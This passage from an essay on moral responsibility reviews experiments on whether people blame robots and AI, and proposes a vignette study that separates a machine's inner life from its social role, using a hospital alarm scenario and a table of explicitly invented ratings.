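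People with different opinions also have to give the same answer on this scale. Someone who thinks the robot did nothing blameworthy will choose 1, "no blame at all", and so will someone who denies that a robot is a candidate for blame. Philosophers are divided over whether it is. A high rating is just as ambiguous, because Joo defined blame as ascribing responsibility for a transgression, which people can do with or without resentment.

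The way a story is written can also largely determine whom people hold responsible. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, people read about a legal decision in which an AI had a small, moderate or large part. The AI's average responsibility rating rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76 out of 7, while the human's fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87. These large differences mainly show that people noticed who was in charge in the story.

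It helps to study people who have a real reason to be angry at a robot. The robot Robovie miscounted what players had found in a game, and the mistake cost them money. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) quotes Peter Kahn, who led the study, asking whether people see a robot as "just a tool" or as something they can hold responsible. Players who argue with a robot over money are at least reacting to it rather than imagining how they would react. But the experimenters were secretly speaking for Robovie, so the players were responding to a robot that seemed more socially skilled than it was.

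### A study that would separate the two views

None of these experiments varied a machine's inner life separately from its social role. Joo's Tay had both a personality and a place among people, and Gall and Stanton varied their teammates' rank but gave no information about what the teammates understood.

A better experiment could use stories about a hospital ward where a machine silences one patient's alarm so that the others can sleep. The patient gets much worse before anyone notices. In half the stories, readers learn that the machine understands what the alarm means and cares what happens to patients. In the other half, they learn that it only matches patterns and that nothing matters to it. Separately, half the stories say that the hospital has appointed the machine as a night nurse, introduced it to the patients and made it answer for its decisions at a weekly review. In the rest,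 a technician has left it connected after a trial and nobody has given it a job. In every version, the machine has the same casing, has no name and silences the alarm in the same way.

These invented ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what we might expect if people's blame followed the machine's inner life, its role, or only the two together:

| Machine | Inner life | Role | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
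| Understands and cares, appointed as nurse | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Understands and cares, no job | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Matches patterns, appointed as nurse | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Matches patterns, no job | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The effect of inner life is the average of the top two rows minus the average of the bottom two. It is 5 − 2 = 3 points in the first column of ratings, 3.5 − 3.5 = 0 in the second and 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 in the third. The third pattern would fit Sullins's view, which requires both a role and signs of understanding.

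A role also brings duties, so we would blame a human nurse more than a human visitor for silencing the alarm, though we can blame both. The experiment should therefore include a human nurse and a human visitor, and ask both whether it makes sense to blame each agent and how much blame each deserves. Losing the job makes the human less blameworthy, but blaming her still makes sense. If people thought blaming the machine made no sense once it lost the job, they would be treating its role as part of what makes it a candidate for blame, which is much closer to the social view.

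The researchers would also have to check that participants understood the descriptions as intended. Participants might assume that anything a hospital appoints as a nurse must understand something, and the role would then affect blame by suggesting that the machine has a mind. The researchers should therefore ask what the machine understands and feels, and whether it had a duty to the patient. Another version could describe a machine that understands but feels nothing, since Véliz and Semler disagree about whether understanding alone would be enough for blame. Before showing any rating scales, the researchers should ask who, if anyone, ought to answer for what happened, so that participants can name the hospital or nobody. They could question participants again a week later, after the participants have read arguments on both sides, to see whether their answers change.

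If people's blame depended on whether the machine had an inner life, defenders of the social view would have to accept that our present practice excludes machines without one, though they could still say that the practice might change. If blame depended on the machine's role, even among people who had read the arguments and believed that the machine understood nothing, defenders of the property view could still call those people mistaken, but they could no longer claim to be only describing what everyone already means by blame.
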